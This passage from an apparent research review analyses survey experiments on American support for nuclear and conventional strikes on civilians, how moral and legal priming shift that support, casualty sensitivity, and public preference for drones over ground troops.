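Slightly more than a fifth of each group chose the strike. The twentyfold difference between the groups in civilians killed per soldier saved had no detectable effect. The corresponding ratios in Sagan and Valentino's survey were 5 and 100.

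These people would not necessarily say that a soldier is worth 1,000 civilians. The calculation treats the ground war as harmless to Iranian civilians because the story gave no estimate of how many it would kill. Some respondents assumed it would kill many, and defended the smaller strike as the option with the fewest deaths on both sides. But even if a respondent imagined 10,000 civilian deaths in the ground war, the ratio for the smaller strike would still be 900 to 1.

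Respondents may also have disbelieved the number of soldiers' deaths. The version with 100 deaths described "heavy losses", stiff resistance and hard fighting still ahead on the road to a well-defended capital. Someone who found 100 deaths implausible and imagined 5,000 would have been weighing 20 civilian deaths against each soldier's life. Nobody has measured how many people did this. Such disbelief would inflate support in the table's lowest-stakes row and understate how much support rises with the number of soldiers at risk.

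The ratio of civilians killed to soldiers saved is a poor summary of how people decided. For two groups in the table, the strike would kill 100 civilians for each soldier it saved. When it would save 1,000 soldiers, 25.5% chose it, and when it would save 20,000, 35.9% did. That gap of about 10 points is slightly more than chance would easily explain. People seem to have been more willing to strike when more Americans were in danger, even though the number of Iranian deaths rose in proportion.

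### Psychic numbing and the "better" bomb

Slovic has long argued that this happens because of psychic numbing, in which each additional life at risk adds less to what people feel, so that 2 million deaths seem little worse than 100,000. The idea borrows from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of decisions under risk, in which the felt value of losses and gains rises steeply at first and then flattens.

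Suppose, for illustration, that concern grows with the square root of the number of deaths. Then 2 million deaths would weigh only about 4.5 times as much as 100,000, although there are 20 times as many. Saving 8,000 soldiers would also matter less if many others still died. Reducing soldiers' deaths from 8,000 to zero would remove about 89 units of concern, while reducing them from 20,000 to 12,000 would remove about 32.

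Slovic and colleagues tested that last prediction with two additional groups, who read that the bomb would cut American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000. Fewer of them chose it than respondents who read that it would cut deaths from 8,000 to zero. The result fits the curve, though people may instead put a special value on a bomb that prevents all further deaths on their own side.

Numbing also explains why the number of civilians had so little influence overall. Across the stakes in the table, 31.6% chose the strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6% chose the one that would kill 2 million. Each person saw only one death toll and so had nothing to compare it with. The difference grew to 14 percentage points when 40,000 soldiers were at stake, perhaps because 40,000 looks large beside 100,000 and small beside 2 million, a reason several respondents gave in their comments.

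Later in the survey, everyone chose again, this time among the ground war and both nuclear strikes. The results depended heavily on which strike people had seen before:

| First strike shown | Chose a nuclear strike at first | Chose the smaller strike when offered both | Chose the larger strike when offered both | Total for nuclear use when offered both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 31.6% | 28.2% | 4.0% | 32.2% |
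| 2 million deaths | 27.6% | 34.9% | 5.1% | 40.0% |

After refusing to kill 2 million people, 169 respondents then agreed to kill 100,000. One wrote that it was "kind of like a bargain". Slovic and colleagues see this as comparative evaluation, in which people accept a terrible option because they compare it with a worse one.

A change of mind is not necessarily a bias, however. Someone who would accept 100,000 deaths but not 2 million can consistently reject the larger strike and then choose the smaller one when it is offered. Responses from people who saw the smaller strike first indicate that, if order had made no difference, total support for nuclear use would have been about 32% in both groups once they had the same three options. It was 40% among those who saw the larger strike first. About 4 points of that group's 12-point rise could therefore reflect consistent preferences, while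 about 8 points came from the order in which people saw the strikes.

Slovic and colleagues also expected a decoy effect, in which adding a clearly inferior option makes another look better, but they did not find one. Offering the larger strike to people who had first considered the smaller one raised total support by less than a point. A few switched to the larger strike, and a few stopped supporting bombing, including one who wrote that soldiers at least "know what they've signed up for". The larger strike made nuclear use more attractive only to people who had seen it first.

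After people chose a strike, the researchers asked how important it had been that killing 100,000 was "somehow better" than killing 2 million. Those who rated this moderately or very important were 46 points more likely to have chosen the smaller strike. This is the largest difference in the study but one of the least informative, because people may have been justifying a choice they had already made.

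### Retribution and punitive attitudes

In the Iran scenarios the enemy always attacks first, so a strike can serve as punishment as well as protection. Slovic and colleagues measured how punitive respondents were with eight questions on matters other than the war, including the death penalty, belief in Hell, whether some people deserve to suffer, abortion, gun rights and closing the southern border. They gave one point for each punitive answer and grouped respondents as low (0–1), medium (2–4) or high (5–8).

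| Punitiveness | Preferred strike killing 100,000 | Preferred strike killing 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 8% |
| Medium | 35% | 28% |
| High | 47% | 43% |

The high and low punitiveness groups differed most when the military case for the strike was weakest. With 100 soldiers at stake, 42% of highly punitive people chose to kill 100,000 civilians, compared with one of the 69 people in the low group. A wish to protect soldiers can hardly explain all of that difference, since everyone read about the same 100 soldiers. But even highly punitive people mostly rejected the strike when the story mentioned no American deaths, so they seem to have needed some soldiers in danger, even if only a few, to justify it.

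The low group comes closest to holding a taboo. Its support for the larger strike stayed between about 2% and 14% however many soldiers were at stake, with no steady rise. But its support for the smaller strike rose from 1% to 29% as the number of soldiers grew from 100 to 40,000. Since both strikes were nuclear, this looks more like a refusal to kill millions of people than a rule against using nuclear weapons. Each figure is based on only about 60 people, so the pattern needs to be replicated with a larger sample.

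Most respondents also considered their choice virtuous, including about 70% of those who chose the ground war both times and about 65% of those who supported a strike. Slovic and colleagues link this to the theory of virtuous violence, which holds that people often hurt others because they believe morality requires it. If so, appeals to conscience may not restrain people who think they are already following it. Experiments that prompt respondents to consider particular laws or moral principles test this directly.

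### Republicans, Democrats and women

Republicans were about twice as likely as Democrats to choose a strike (43.5% to 20.6% for the smaller strike and 38.5% to 17.1% for the larger). Stanford News reported that Republicans and older respondents were also more supportive in the 2015 survey.

The party difference nearly disappeared among people who were equally punitive. In the most punitive group, about 47% of both Democrats and Republicans chose the smaller strike. Slovic and colleagues conclude that Republicans' punitiveness mostly explains their hawkishness. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because four of the eight questions on punitiveness concern guns, abortion, the border and Confederate monuments, which are among the issues that divide the parties. Comparing people with the same score therefore partly means comparing Republicans with Democrats who hold Republican views. In the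 least punitive group, only 13 Republicans judged the smaller strike, compared with 353 Democrats.

Women were more willing than men to use nuclear weapons in all ten comparisons where the story gave a number of American deaths. Across all the stakes, about 36% of women and 28% of men chose the smaller strike, while 32% of women and 23% of men chose the larger. Sagan and Valentino had already found women at least as hawkish as men in the Iran scenario. These results are surprising because, in polls on Hiroshima, women had become far less approving of the bombing than men.

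Slovic and colleagues suggest that women care more about protecting the troops. They note that men were more willing than women to use nuclear weapons when the story didn't mention American deaths. But men led by only 2 points for the smaller strike and 5 for the larger, well within the margin of error for groups of about 100, so it is safer to say that the difference between men and women disappeared. Women who chose a strike were also more likely than men to prefer it only slightly, which fits the idea that many disliked the bombing and chose it to protect the soldiers.

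### Why was support lower in 2024?

Both Iran studies included a choice between losing 20,000 soldiers and killing 100,000 civilians in a nuclear strike. In 2015, 56% of Americans preferred the strike, compared with 45.9% in 2024. The often-quoted 59% or 60% from the earlier study measures approval of the strike rather than preference for it. The 2024 figure comes from 205 people and has a margin of error of about 7 points. If the earlier figure has a similar margin, the true gap could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 20 points.

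Differences between the samples probably explain some of the gap between the two studies. The earlier study used a representative sample, while the later one used Prolific volunteers, about 85% of whom had at least some college education. The volunteers were also younger than American adults in general, with an average age of 41, and older people had been more supportive in 2015. The balance of parties can't be the main reason, because 36% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans in the matching 2024 group chose the strike. At those rates, a sample would have to be almost nine-tenths Republican to reach 56%.

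Differences in the stories respondents read may help explain the gap. The form of the question can't, since both figures measure preference. In 2015 respondents read that the war had already killed more than 10,000 Americans. In 2024 they read that it had killed 2,403 sailors at the start and "many" troops since, which gave them less to avenge and perhaps less reason to believe that 20,000 more would die. Small changes to this scenario can greatly affect support. An article in Iran Daily by the director of a research group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst reports that support dropped dramatically when her team altered the format, especially when it prompted people to think about ethics or law.

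Americans may also have become less willing to use nuclear weapons. UMass Amherst reports that the same group has since argued that the nuclear taboo may be strengthening. But the shift it describes came after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in 2025, so it could not have affected answers from September 2024. To separate a change in opinion from a change in method, researchers would need to give the 2015 story, word for word, to a new sample recruited in the same way.

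## When do moral and legal rules still hold people back?

The 2015 Iran scenario did not mention law or ethics, so respondents chose between invading Iran and bombing a city without being reminded that the bombing would be a war crime. In *The Stopping Power of Norms*, Carpenter and Montgomery (2020) reran the scenario to test whether this omission had inflated support for the strike.

### Asking about right and wrong first

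*Americans to Trump*, published by OpenGlobalRights, describes a survey of 2,500 Americans conducted through the polling company YouGov. It used the same numbers as the original experiment, 100,000 Iranian civilians against 20,000 American troops. One group answered the original question on a six-point scale from continuing the ground war to striking the city. Other groups were first asked whether deliberately attacking civilians is legal, or whether it is wrong, and the researchers told some people what the law is. Another group was given no options and wrote what they would do if they were president.

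| Version of the survey | Chose the strike |
|---|---|
| Original question, two options | 57% |
| Same question, after a question about whether attacking civilians is wrong | 46% |
| Free answer | 34% |

Carpenter and Montgomery call the attack saturation bombing, so they apparently used the conventional version of the story. In 2015, 67% of respondents who read that version preferred the attack to the invasion. If Carpenter and Montgomery did use it, support was 10 points lower in their sample before they changed anything, and their results are evidence about noncombatant immunity but offer little about a nuclear taboo.

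The moral question lowered support by 11 points, as much as the gap between nuclear and conventional bombing in the original survey, even though it was abstract and gave no new facts about the war. But about 80% of the people who answered it agreed that attacking civilians is wrong, and 46% then chose to attack them, so at least about 26% did both (80 + 46 − 100 = 26). These people hold the norm in some sense, but they set it aside to save soldiers.

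Some of the 11 points may come from a wish to look consistent. A person who has just told a researcher that attacking civilians is wrong may hesitate to recommend it a minute later. Carpenter and Montgomery would reply that people would feel the same pressure in a real crisis, because human rights groups, international organizations and some politicians would bring up the law. "Norms matter when they are invoked," Montgomery told a conference, according to UMass Amherst. That seems right, but supporters of the strike would also make their case, and no group in the experiment heard both sides.

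The gap was bigger on the question about the law, but it is harder to interpret. Among people who knew that attacking civilians is illegal, 45% chose the strike, compared with 72% of those who got the law wrong. The researchers could not randomly assign people to know the law, and those who knew it may also have differed in education or politics. Some respondents may also have fitted their view of the law to the choice they had just made. *Breaking Bad?* (Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen, 2020) found that people were much more likely to call the bombing of civilians legal if they were asked after stating a preference in the Iran scenario rather than before it.

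*Breaking Bad?* also finds that telling people about earlier survey findings can increase support for war crimes, presumably because a headline saying that most Americans would accept such acts makes them seem normal. Researchers who publicize high support for a strike on a city may therefore be increasing that support.

In the free answers, nearly half of the group refused both options. They wanted to negotiate, withdraw, bomb only military targets or never have entered the war. Another 34% chose the strike, which leaves roughly a fifth for the ground war, so about two-thirds of those who accepted either option still picked the bombing. The free answers therefore show how many people reject the dilemma, but are not evidence that those who accept it have become more merciful. Sagan and Valentino's version with a peace deal gave a similar result, with about 40% choosing the strike. Together,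 the two surveys suggest that between a third and two-fifths of Americans would bomb the city even when they could do something else.

### What the two teams disagree about

Sagan and Valentino replied in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, a published exchange with Carpenter and Montgomery, by restating their original figures and their conclusion that Americans' commitment to noncombatant immunity is "shallow". They also pointed out that they had found the support for the strike deeply troubling and had proposed research on interventions that might reduce it. Carpenter and Montgomery's moral question can be seen as one of these interventions. Americans' commitment is arguably still shallow if it strengthens when someone asks about it and weakens when nobody does.

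The two sets of results don't conflict much, but the teams disagree about which version of the survey resembles a real war. Carpenter and Montgomery think a public debate would be full of references to the Geneva Conventions, which would make 46% or 34% the better forecast. If a president ordered a strike before any such debate, the original question would give the better forecast.

The teams had a similar disagreement in 2019, when Sagan, Valentino and Alida Haworth surveyed Americans about a conflict with North Korea and reported "a shocking willingness to support the killing of enemy civilians". Carpenter objected in *Americans Are Shockingly Willing to Kill Civilians?* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2019) that 77% of respondents had opposed killing civilians, whether by nuclear or conventional means. They disagreed about whether the remaining 23% is a lot, not about the figure itself.

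### Does the weapon matter if the death toll is the same?

The conjoint experiment by Allison and colleagues varied the weapon independently of the deaths it caused, so it separates dislike of the weapon from dislike of the deaths better than most studies do. The table gives the average approval that the study's regression results imply for a strike on a Russian factory with a 65% chance of success. The scale runs from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval).

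| Weapon | "Some" deaths | "Many" deaths | "A massive amount" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 3.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Conventional | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Cluster munitions | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Chemical | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Biological | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Nuclear | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

People objected more to a nuclear strike that would kill "some" than to a conventional strike that would kill "a massive amount". If they had cared only about deaths and success, the six rows would be identical.

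In Allison and colleagues' study, the type of weapon mattered at least as much as respondents said it did. The researchers conclude that casualties influence people most and the type of weapon comes second, which matches how respondents described themselves: 71.4% said the number of casualties was very important to their choices, and 57.6% said the same of the weapon. But the weapon had the larger effect on respondents' ratings. On average, going from a conventional to a nuclear weapon lowered approval by 0.91 of a point, while going from "some" deaths to "a massive amount" lowered it by 0.57. Neither comparison is definitive, since a study with a wider range of death tolls would have found a larger effect of casualties.

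Respondents gave more weight to the number of deaths and to whether a strike was nuclear than to its chance of success. They were 23 percentage points more likely to choose a strike with few deaths and a 65% chance of success than one with massive deaths and a 95% chance. When choosing between a nuclear strike with a 95% chance of success and a non-nuclear one with a 65% chance, they chose the non-nuclear strike 76% of the time, even though it was seven times as likely to fail, as the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?* notes.

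The six weapons mostly fall into two groups rather than a steady progression from cyber to nuclear. Cyber strikes score only 0.06 of a point higher than conventional ones on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Chemical and biological weapons are almost tied. Allison and colleagues also report the gaps as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons all score more than 0.5 below conventional and cyber ones, but nuclear weapons score only 0.14 below chemical and 0.12 below biological ones. Cluster munitions, which most countries have banned but the United States has not, fall between the two groups, closer to conventional weapons.

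The small gap between nuclear and chemical weapons may explain why other researchers have found the reverse. Michal Smetana and colleagues reported in 2023 that Americans were more averse to chemical than to nuclear weapons, possibly because they associate gas with "rogue" states. This finding is consistent with polls from August 1945, when half of Americans opposed gas and most approved of the atomic bomb. Stated opposition to chemical weapons may also be unreliable, since Blair, Chu and Schwartz found in 2022 that many people who say they hold a taboo against them are "insincere".

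Part of the gap between the rows in the table probably reflects beliefs about consequences rather than aversion to the weapons themselves. Allison and colleagues described casualties in the same words for each weapon, but they couldn't control what respondents imagined. "Some" deaths might mean ten hospital patients after a cyberattack, but ten thousand people and a contaminated coast after a nuclear explosion. The design therefore lacks what methodologists call information equivalence, which requires that a treatment not change people's beliefs about anything in the scenario except the feature under study. The summaries of each weapon that respondents read at the start may have made this worse by reminding them of its typical effects.

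The stakes were also low for Americans. No American soldiers would die if the strike failed, and the factory was supplying warships in a conflict over Japanese claims in the East China Sea. In *Atomic Aversion*, about two-fifths of people chose a nuclear strike on Al Qaeda when it had a 90% chance of success and the conventional strike had a 70% chance. In the conjoint, only 24% chose a nuclear strike, even though the gap in the odds was wider. Allison and colleagues suggest that the figure was also lower because respondents had several non-nuclear weapons to choose from and because Russia and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The study is good evidence that people will give up some effectiveness to avoid a weapon they find repugnant, but it doesn't show that they would accept the deaths of 20,000 soldiers to avoid one.

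### Moral reasons on both sides

Other experiments have varied what people are told about a nuclear attack. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found that vivid information about how an attack would harm civilians lowers support for it, which they attribute partly to moral concern and partly to self-interest. The result is also consistent with psychic numbing, in which large death tolls feel abstract, because a description of burned people conveys some of the suffering that a number leaves out. Schwartz (2024) accepts the result in *The Nuclear Taboo Is a Myth*, although he rejects the idea of a taboo.

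Tyler Bowen, Michael Goldfien and Matthew Graham used factorial experiments, which vary several facts independently to see how they combine. Support for using nuclear weapons fell when respondents read about drawbacks such as casualties and environmental damage. The weight respondents gave to a nuclear weapon's military advantages also depended on its moral drawbacks. Researchers who mention only the advantages, as early researchers largely did, will therefore tend to find that advantages matter a great deal.

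Janina Dill and Livia Schubiger found signs of legal principles in people's choices even without any mention of law. Respondents' preferences often matched the principle of distinction, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and the principle of necessity, which forbids more force than the military aim requires. This is compatible with the four-country study in which Dill and colleagues concluded that categorical prohibitions do little to shape opinion. People can want fewer civilian deaths, and no pointless ones, without accepting that any number of soldiers must die to avoid killing civilians deliberately. Someone who thinks this way agrees with the law in most situations but departs from it in the Iran scenario.

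Moral beliefs can also increase support for a strike. Brian Rathbun and Rachel Stein find evidence that some people favor using nuclear weapons on moral grounds. According to Schwartz, researchers often miss this because they assume that being moral means caring equally about everyone. A person who believes that a country's first duty is to its own soldiers, or that an aggressor deserves punishment, can in good conscience approve of bombing a city.

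### Judging other countries' wars

If people object to nuclear weapons as such, they should object no matter who uses them. But NSC-68, an influential American strategy paper of 1950, predicted that Americans would rally behind their own government in a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, while more people abroad, including in allied Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just. Schwartz adapted the Al Qaeda and Iran scenarios for experiments in the United States and India to test whether people judge foreign governments more harshly than their own.

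Approval of the strike did not differ to a statistically significant degree between respondents' own government and an ally or partner, and neither did how moral people thought it was. Support was between 37% and 54% even when a foreign country did the bombing. People gave less support to countries that were neither allies nor partners, but they did so for conventional weapons too, so respondents seem to have been reacting more to the country than to a norm against the bomb.

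This is hard to reconcile with a taboo. A rule that applies mainly to outsiders is closer to group loyalty, and Schwartz explains the pattern with the theory of virtuous violence, applied to allies as well as compatriots. He concedes that a weaker norm exists. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, and the stories stressed the benefits of a strike, yet in most cases about half or more of respondents did not support one. He also objects that many studies finding more restraint involve an enemy, such as Russia or North Korea, that could strike back. Fear alone might produce the same answers in those studies, and the same objection applies to Allison's conjoint.

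The laws of war affect how people judge foreign fighters. In 2019, researchers surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain and France on an unnamed conflict between a government and an armed opposition group. Respondents read that each side had been "following" or "violating" international laws on how combatants may fight, and only that word varied. On a scale from 0 to 1, average approval was between 0.55 and 0.60 for fighters who followed the law and between 0.35 and 0.40 for those who violated it. The effect was largest in Britain and smallest in France. Respondents who approved of law-abiding fighters did so partly because they thought following the law was morally right and partly because they thought it improved the fighters' reputation.

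Since 0.5 on that scale means neither approval nor disapproval, respondents slightly approved of fighters who obeyed the law and viewed violators somewhat less favorably. The experiment had no control group that read nothing about compliance, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from rewarding compliance and how much from punishing violations.

Support for sending troops was much weaker. When the opposition obeyed the law, the share of Americans who would send troops to help it rose from about 8.5% to 16%, and in France the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. A smaller American survey in 2024 also varied how much the conflict mattered to the United States. Compliance with the law made more difference when American interests were high. For the foreign government, compliance raised approval from 0.35 to 0.55 when those interests were high and from 0.43 to 0.53 when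 they were low.

Respondents' disapproval of a foreign army's war crimes is encouraging for anyone who hopes that such armies will behave well to win Western support. It is weaker evidence about restraint in one's own country's wars, because respondents gave up nothing by disapproving. In the Iran scenario, by contrast, obeying the law would mean the deaths of 20,000 compatriots.

### Are norms and calculation really rivals?

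Most of these experiments test whether moral norms or calculation has more influence on people's choices. Some international relations scholars object that this contrast is too crude, because norms and calculation each cover several mechanisms that would have different effects.

A country that calculates the consequences of using a weapon may hold back because retaliation would be catastrophic or because it thinks retaliation is likely. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower threatened massive nuclear retaliation, which would have been devastating, but critics doubted that he would carry out a threat that amounted to suicide. Allison and colleagues play down fear of retaliation, but their evidence covers only its likelihood. Expectations of a Chinese counterattack barely varied between favored and disfavored weapons: 87.1% of respondents expected one after a conventional attack and 87.6% after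 a chemical attack. Respondents thought cluster munitions were the most likely to provoke a counterattack and still preferred them to nuclear weapons. The likelihood of retaliation therefore can't explain the order of preference. But the researchers didn't ask how bad the counterattack would be. A person who expects missiles in reply to missiles may expect a nuclear bomb in reply to a nuclear bomb, so the severity of retaliation could still explain the preference.

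The critics accept that researchers have mostly been careful to separate two moral rules, the nuclear taboo and noncombatant immunity. The distinction matters more as nuclear weapons become more accurate. The American B61-12 bomb can explode with as little as 0.3 kilotons of force, compared with 300 for a Minuteman III missile, and may land within five meters of its target. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated that an American attack on China's missile silos would kill 3 to 4 million people with Minuteman missiles and perhaps as few as 700 with precise low-yield weapons. People who hold the nuclear taboo would reject both attacks, but those who object only to killing civilians might accept the second, and a reminder of the laws of war could even make them more comfortable with it.

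Carpenter and Montgomery's results concern noncombatant immunity, so they give no reason to expect resistance to a nuclear strike that would kill few civilians, but the conjoint experiment gives some. The gap between nuclear and conventional weapons was widest, at about 1.1 points, when both would kill "some" civilians. It should have disappeared there if people disliked nuclear weapons only because they kill many civilians. This is evidence against the fear that precision alone would make nuclear weapons acceptable, though respondents read a general summary, and a government promoting a small, accurate bomb would describe it very differently. Allison and colleagues expect perceived precision to matter for other weapons too, including conventional ones with AI targeting, which they did not test.

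The critics mainly object that researchers treat a norm as a fixed constraint that people either obey or ignore. They say people hold several conflicting norms and argue about which one applies. Supporters of a nuclear strike in these surveys often appeal to self-defense, which is also a moral principle. The 26% or more who called attacking civilians wrong and then chose to do it may therefore have put a duty to protect soldiers above a duty to spare civilians, rather than abandoning a norm because the benefits were large enough, as the usual contrast between norms and benefits implies.

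The same number of people are willing to bomb the city under either reading, so the objection doesn't make the public any more restrained than the surveys suggest. But the two readings differ on what might change people's minds. If respondents were only counting lives, a different casualty estimate should move them most, whereas people torn between two duties should respond to arguments about which duty comes first. An experiment could test this by giving one group the case for sparing civilians, another the case for protecting soldiers, and a third both. Carpenter and Montgomery's moral question mentioned only the duty to spare civilians, so their results can't be used to predict how the third group would choose.

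## Does the wish to avoid casualties lead people to prefer machines to soldiers?

In the Iran experiments, respondents could spare their own soldiers by killing a great many civilians. Machines seem to offer a less deadly way to spare soldiers, because a government can send a drone where it would otherwise send troops. If people turn against wars mainly because their soldiers die, a war fought by machines should be easier to support. This argument depends on casualty sensitivity, or how much support for a war or operation falls as one's own losses rise. Scholars have disagreed about how strong this effect is since the Vietnam War.

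### Mueller's logarithm

In the early 1970s, the political scientist John Mueller compared polls on the Korean and Vietnam wars with the total number of American casualties, including the wounded, at the time of each poll. In both wars, support fell quickly at first and then more slowly. It dropped by about 15 percentage points each time total casualties grew tenfold:

support = *a* − 15 × log₁₀(total casualties)

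Here *a* is a constant that sets the level of support for a particular war. Suppose 60% of people support a war when it has caused 1,000 casualties. Under the formula, support falls to 45% after 10,000 casualties and 30% after 100,000, so the first 9,000 additional casualties reduce support as much as the next 90,000. Each doubling of casualties lowers support by about 4.5 percentage points.

In a passage quoted in *Mueller on Iraq*, Mueller argues that reluctant supporters turn against a war early, and that the more committed supporters who remain are less likely to change their minds after further losses. The curve resembles psychic numbing, but his explanation doesn't require anyone to feel less about later deaths.

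A weakness of the formula is that total casualties can only rise, so anything else that wore down support over time, such as a stalemate, would produce a similar curve. Gartner and Segura, in *War, casualties, and public opinion*, reanalyzed Mueller's data and found that recent casualties also matter when losses are accelerating. The formula would predict the same support for two wars with 20,000 casualties each, even if one had 200 casualties last month and the other had 3,000. A national total also misses local differences. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) reports that Gartner, Segura and Michael Wilkening found that support for the Vietnam War varied with how much a community had suffered.

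### Fear of deaths or fear of defeat?

Peter Feaver and Christopher Gelpi call the public "defeat phobic, not casualty phobic". They and Jason Reifler argue that people will tolerate many deaths as long as they expect to win.

Korea offers some evidence for their view. By December 1950, after China had intervened and defeated American forces repeatedly, support for the war had fallen to 39%, according to History News Network. It recovered a few months later, once American troops were advancing again, although American deaths had passed 20,000. Mueller's formula cannot produce such a recovery. Sidman and Norpoth (2012) used longer series of polls from Korea and Vietnam and found that the prospect of victory affected support for both wars, while casualties had a weak effect, if any.

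The Iraq War is harder to explain with the theory that people support a war when they expect to win it. Louis Klarevas argued against the theory in *Casualties, Polls, and the Iraq War*, an exchange with Reifler and Gelpi. In June 2006, 54% of Americans expected the war to succeed eventually, yet about 60% disapproved of how President Bush was handling it. Klarevas concluded that expecting victory does not produce support. But both figures could be true if only about 14% of the public held both views (54 + 60 − 100 = 14), and a person can dislike a president's handling of a war while still supporting the war.

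His other objection is stronger. In a survey from the 1990s, Feaver and Gelpi asked how many American deaths would be acceptable to stop Iraq from getting weapons of mass destruction. The average answer was about 30,000, which they publicized as evidence of high tolerance for casualties. But a few enormous answers had pulled up the average. The most common answer was 100, and the median was 500, so at least half the public would apparently have accepted no more than 500 deaths.

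It is also unclear whether confidence that a war will succeed increases support for it or the reverse, since people who already back a war may tell pollsters that it will succeed. The evidence suggests that deaths and expected success both affect support, but polls taken during wars can't fully separate their effects.

### Why machines should make force easier to support

The idea that machines would solve this political problem predates the armed drone. Lorell and Kelley (1985) wrote *Casualties, Public Opinion, and Presidential Policy During the Vietnam War* for an Air Force project on unmanned systems that would help allies fight while keeping Americans out of direct combat. They judged that casualties were probably the most important cause of falling public support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam, and that forces designed to avoid casualties would therefore widen "the range of politically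 feasible options" for a president. Lorell and Kelley considered this an advantage, but many critics of drones who make the same prediction consider it a danger, because they see the public's dislike of losses as a check on unnecessary wars.

Jonathan Caverley's *Democratic Militarism* (2014) argues that voters can rationally support aggressive policies when their military can replace soldiers with expensive equipment. In Caverley's account, wealthier taxpayers fund a disproportionate share of that equipment, so the average voter gets the benefits of military force at little expense or personal risk and has reason to favor more of it.

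If Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler are right, sparing soldiers should matter less, and machines would raise support mainly when people thought using them made victory more likely.

### What happened when a drone replaced the troops

Ordinary polls can't test these predictions because, as the think tank CNAS (2016) pointed out, they ask whether people approve of drone strikes without comparing drones to other options. Walsh and Schulzke made that comparison in a series of experiments with Americans. All of their drones had remote human pilots, so the experiments are about removing soldiers from danger while people still make the decisions.

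The first experiment was a conjoint in which 1,000 adults imagined they were the secretary of defense and chose between pairs of proposed attacks. The descriptions didn't mention the risk to American forces. The table shows how some features of an attack changed the chance that respondents would choose it.

| Change in the proposed attack | Effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Aircraft with a crew of two instead of a drone | −1.4 (could be chance) |
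| Ground troops instead of a drone | −7.3 |
| High instead of low likelihood of civilian casualties | −15.9 |
| High instead of low likelihood of success | +18.3 |
| Protecting oil shipments instead of denying al Qaeda a safe haven | −10.9 |

Respondents preferred drones to ground troops, and this held among both Republicans and Democrats. But success and civilian casualties each mattered more than twice as much. Casualty sensitivity doesn't easily explain the result for crewed aircraft. Respondents were almost as willing to choose air strikes by crewed aircraft as drone strikes, even though they rated the air strikes as markedly riskier for American personnel when Walsh and Schulzke asked afterward. Perhaps a risk to two officers was too small to matter, or people disliked something else about ground troops, such as the prospect of a longer war.

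The second experiment used a news story about a planned US attack on al Qaeda bases in Yemen. Depending on the version, the attack would use drones, bombs dropped from airplanes or paratroopers. The drone version said that no American personnel would be at risk, and the airplane version said that the militants probably had no weapons that could hit the planes. In a representative sample, the odds of giving the attack a higher rating were 28% lower for paratroopers than for drones, after adjusting for party, age and other traits. If 40% of people gave the drone strike the top rating, about 32% would give it to the paratrooper attack. Without the adjustment, the difference was smaller and the evidence for it weaker. A second sample, of online volunteers, showed a somewhat larger gap. Drones and airplanes again received similar support.

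Respondents expected more American casualties from an attack by paratroopers than from one by drones or airplanes, but thought all three about equally likely to succeed and to kill civilians. This suggests that people preferred drones because they spare soldiers rather than because they work better. Walsh and Schulzke acknowledge that the evidence is only suggestive, because the stories had told respondents that the drones and airplanes were safe.

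The third experiment, with about 3,700 online volunteers, varied the purpose of the attack. Replacing drones with troops cut approval by 15 to 20 points when the goal was to stop a genocide, protect oil shipping or save a friendly government from rebels. A drop that large could turn a clear majority into a minority, though Walsh and Schulzke call the effect of drones modest. The drop was about half as large when the goal was to fight terrorists. Respondents also supported using ground troops to attack terrorists more than using drones for any other purpose.

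That pattern could be due to chance, because the regression results show no statistically significant difference between the weapon's effect in the terrorism story and its effect in the other stories. If the pattern is real, machines add the most support to the wars that people consider least important, which is what the critics fear. The experiment does establish that the goal matters a great deal whichever weapon is used.

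### Do drones make people careless about alternatives?

Critics of drones often describe the danger as moral hazard, people's tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the consequences. Walsh and Schulzke tested this with a story about insurgents who threatened a bridge in Iraq. Some respondents read that alternatives to an American attack, such as flying in more Iraqi troops, were likely to work, and others read that they were unlikely to. If drones made war seem free of consequences, people who read about drones should have ignored the alternatives.

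Good peaceful alternatives made people 10 to 20 percentage points less likely to support the attack, whether it involved drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. The effect was slightly weaker for drones than for troops, and with about 380 people per weapon, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between weapons. It is good evidence that drones don't make people completely indifferent to peaceful options, but it doesn't rule out a weaker form of moral hazard.

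Drones may even make people stricter about civilian deaths. In another experiment, people led to expect an accurate weapon expressed more regret about civilian casualties than people led to expect an inaccurate one, although both groups read about the same outcome. Concern for civilians also fell when the aircraft had a pilot aboard, even though the insurgents could not attack it. In the Iran scenarios, danger to soldiers seemed to displace concern for civilians, and removing that danger may restore some of that concern.

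*The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* reports a survey experiment from March 2021 in which respondents' judgments of a strike's legitimacy depended on why a country used drones and who restrained it, as well as on soldiers' safety. Respondents considered strikes under outside control more legitimate.

### When the weather chooses the weapon

The drone experiments, like the conjoint by Allison and colleagues, may lack information equivalence, a term from Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey's *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (2018). Random assignment cannot fix this flaw because it doesn't control what respondents infer from the text.

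A story about drones may change readers' beliefs about more than the danger to soldiers. Leaders may choose drones when ground troops would be in unusual danger, so readers can treat the choice of weapon as a clue about the enemy. Suppose the weapon itself has no effect, but 60% of people support attacking a well-armed enemy and 50% support attacking a weak one. If 80% of those who read about drones imagine a well-armed enemy, their support will be 58%. If only 30% of those who read about troops do so, theirs will be 53%. A researcher would find a 5-point preference for drones that had nothing to do with saving soldiers. (These figures are invented.)

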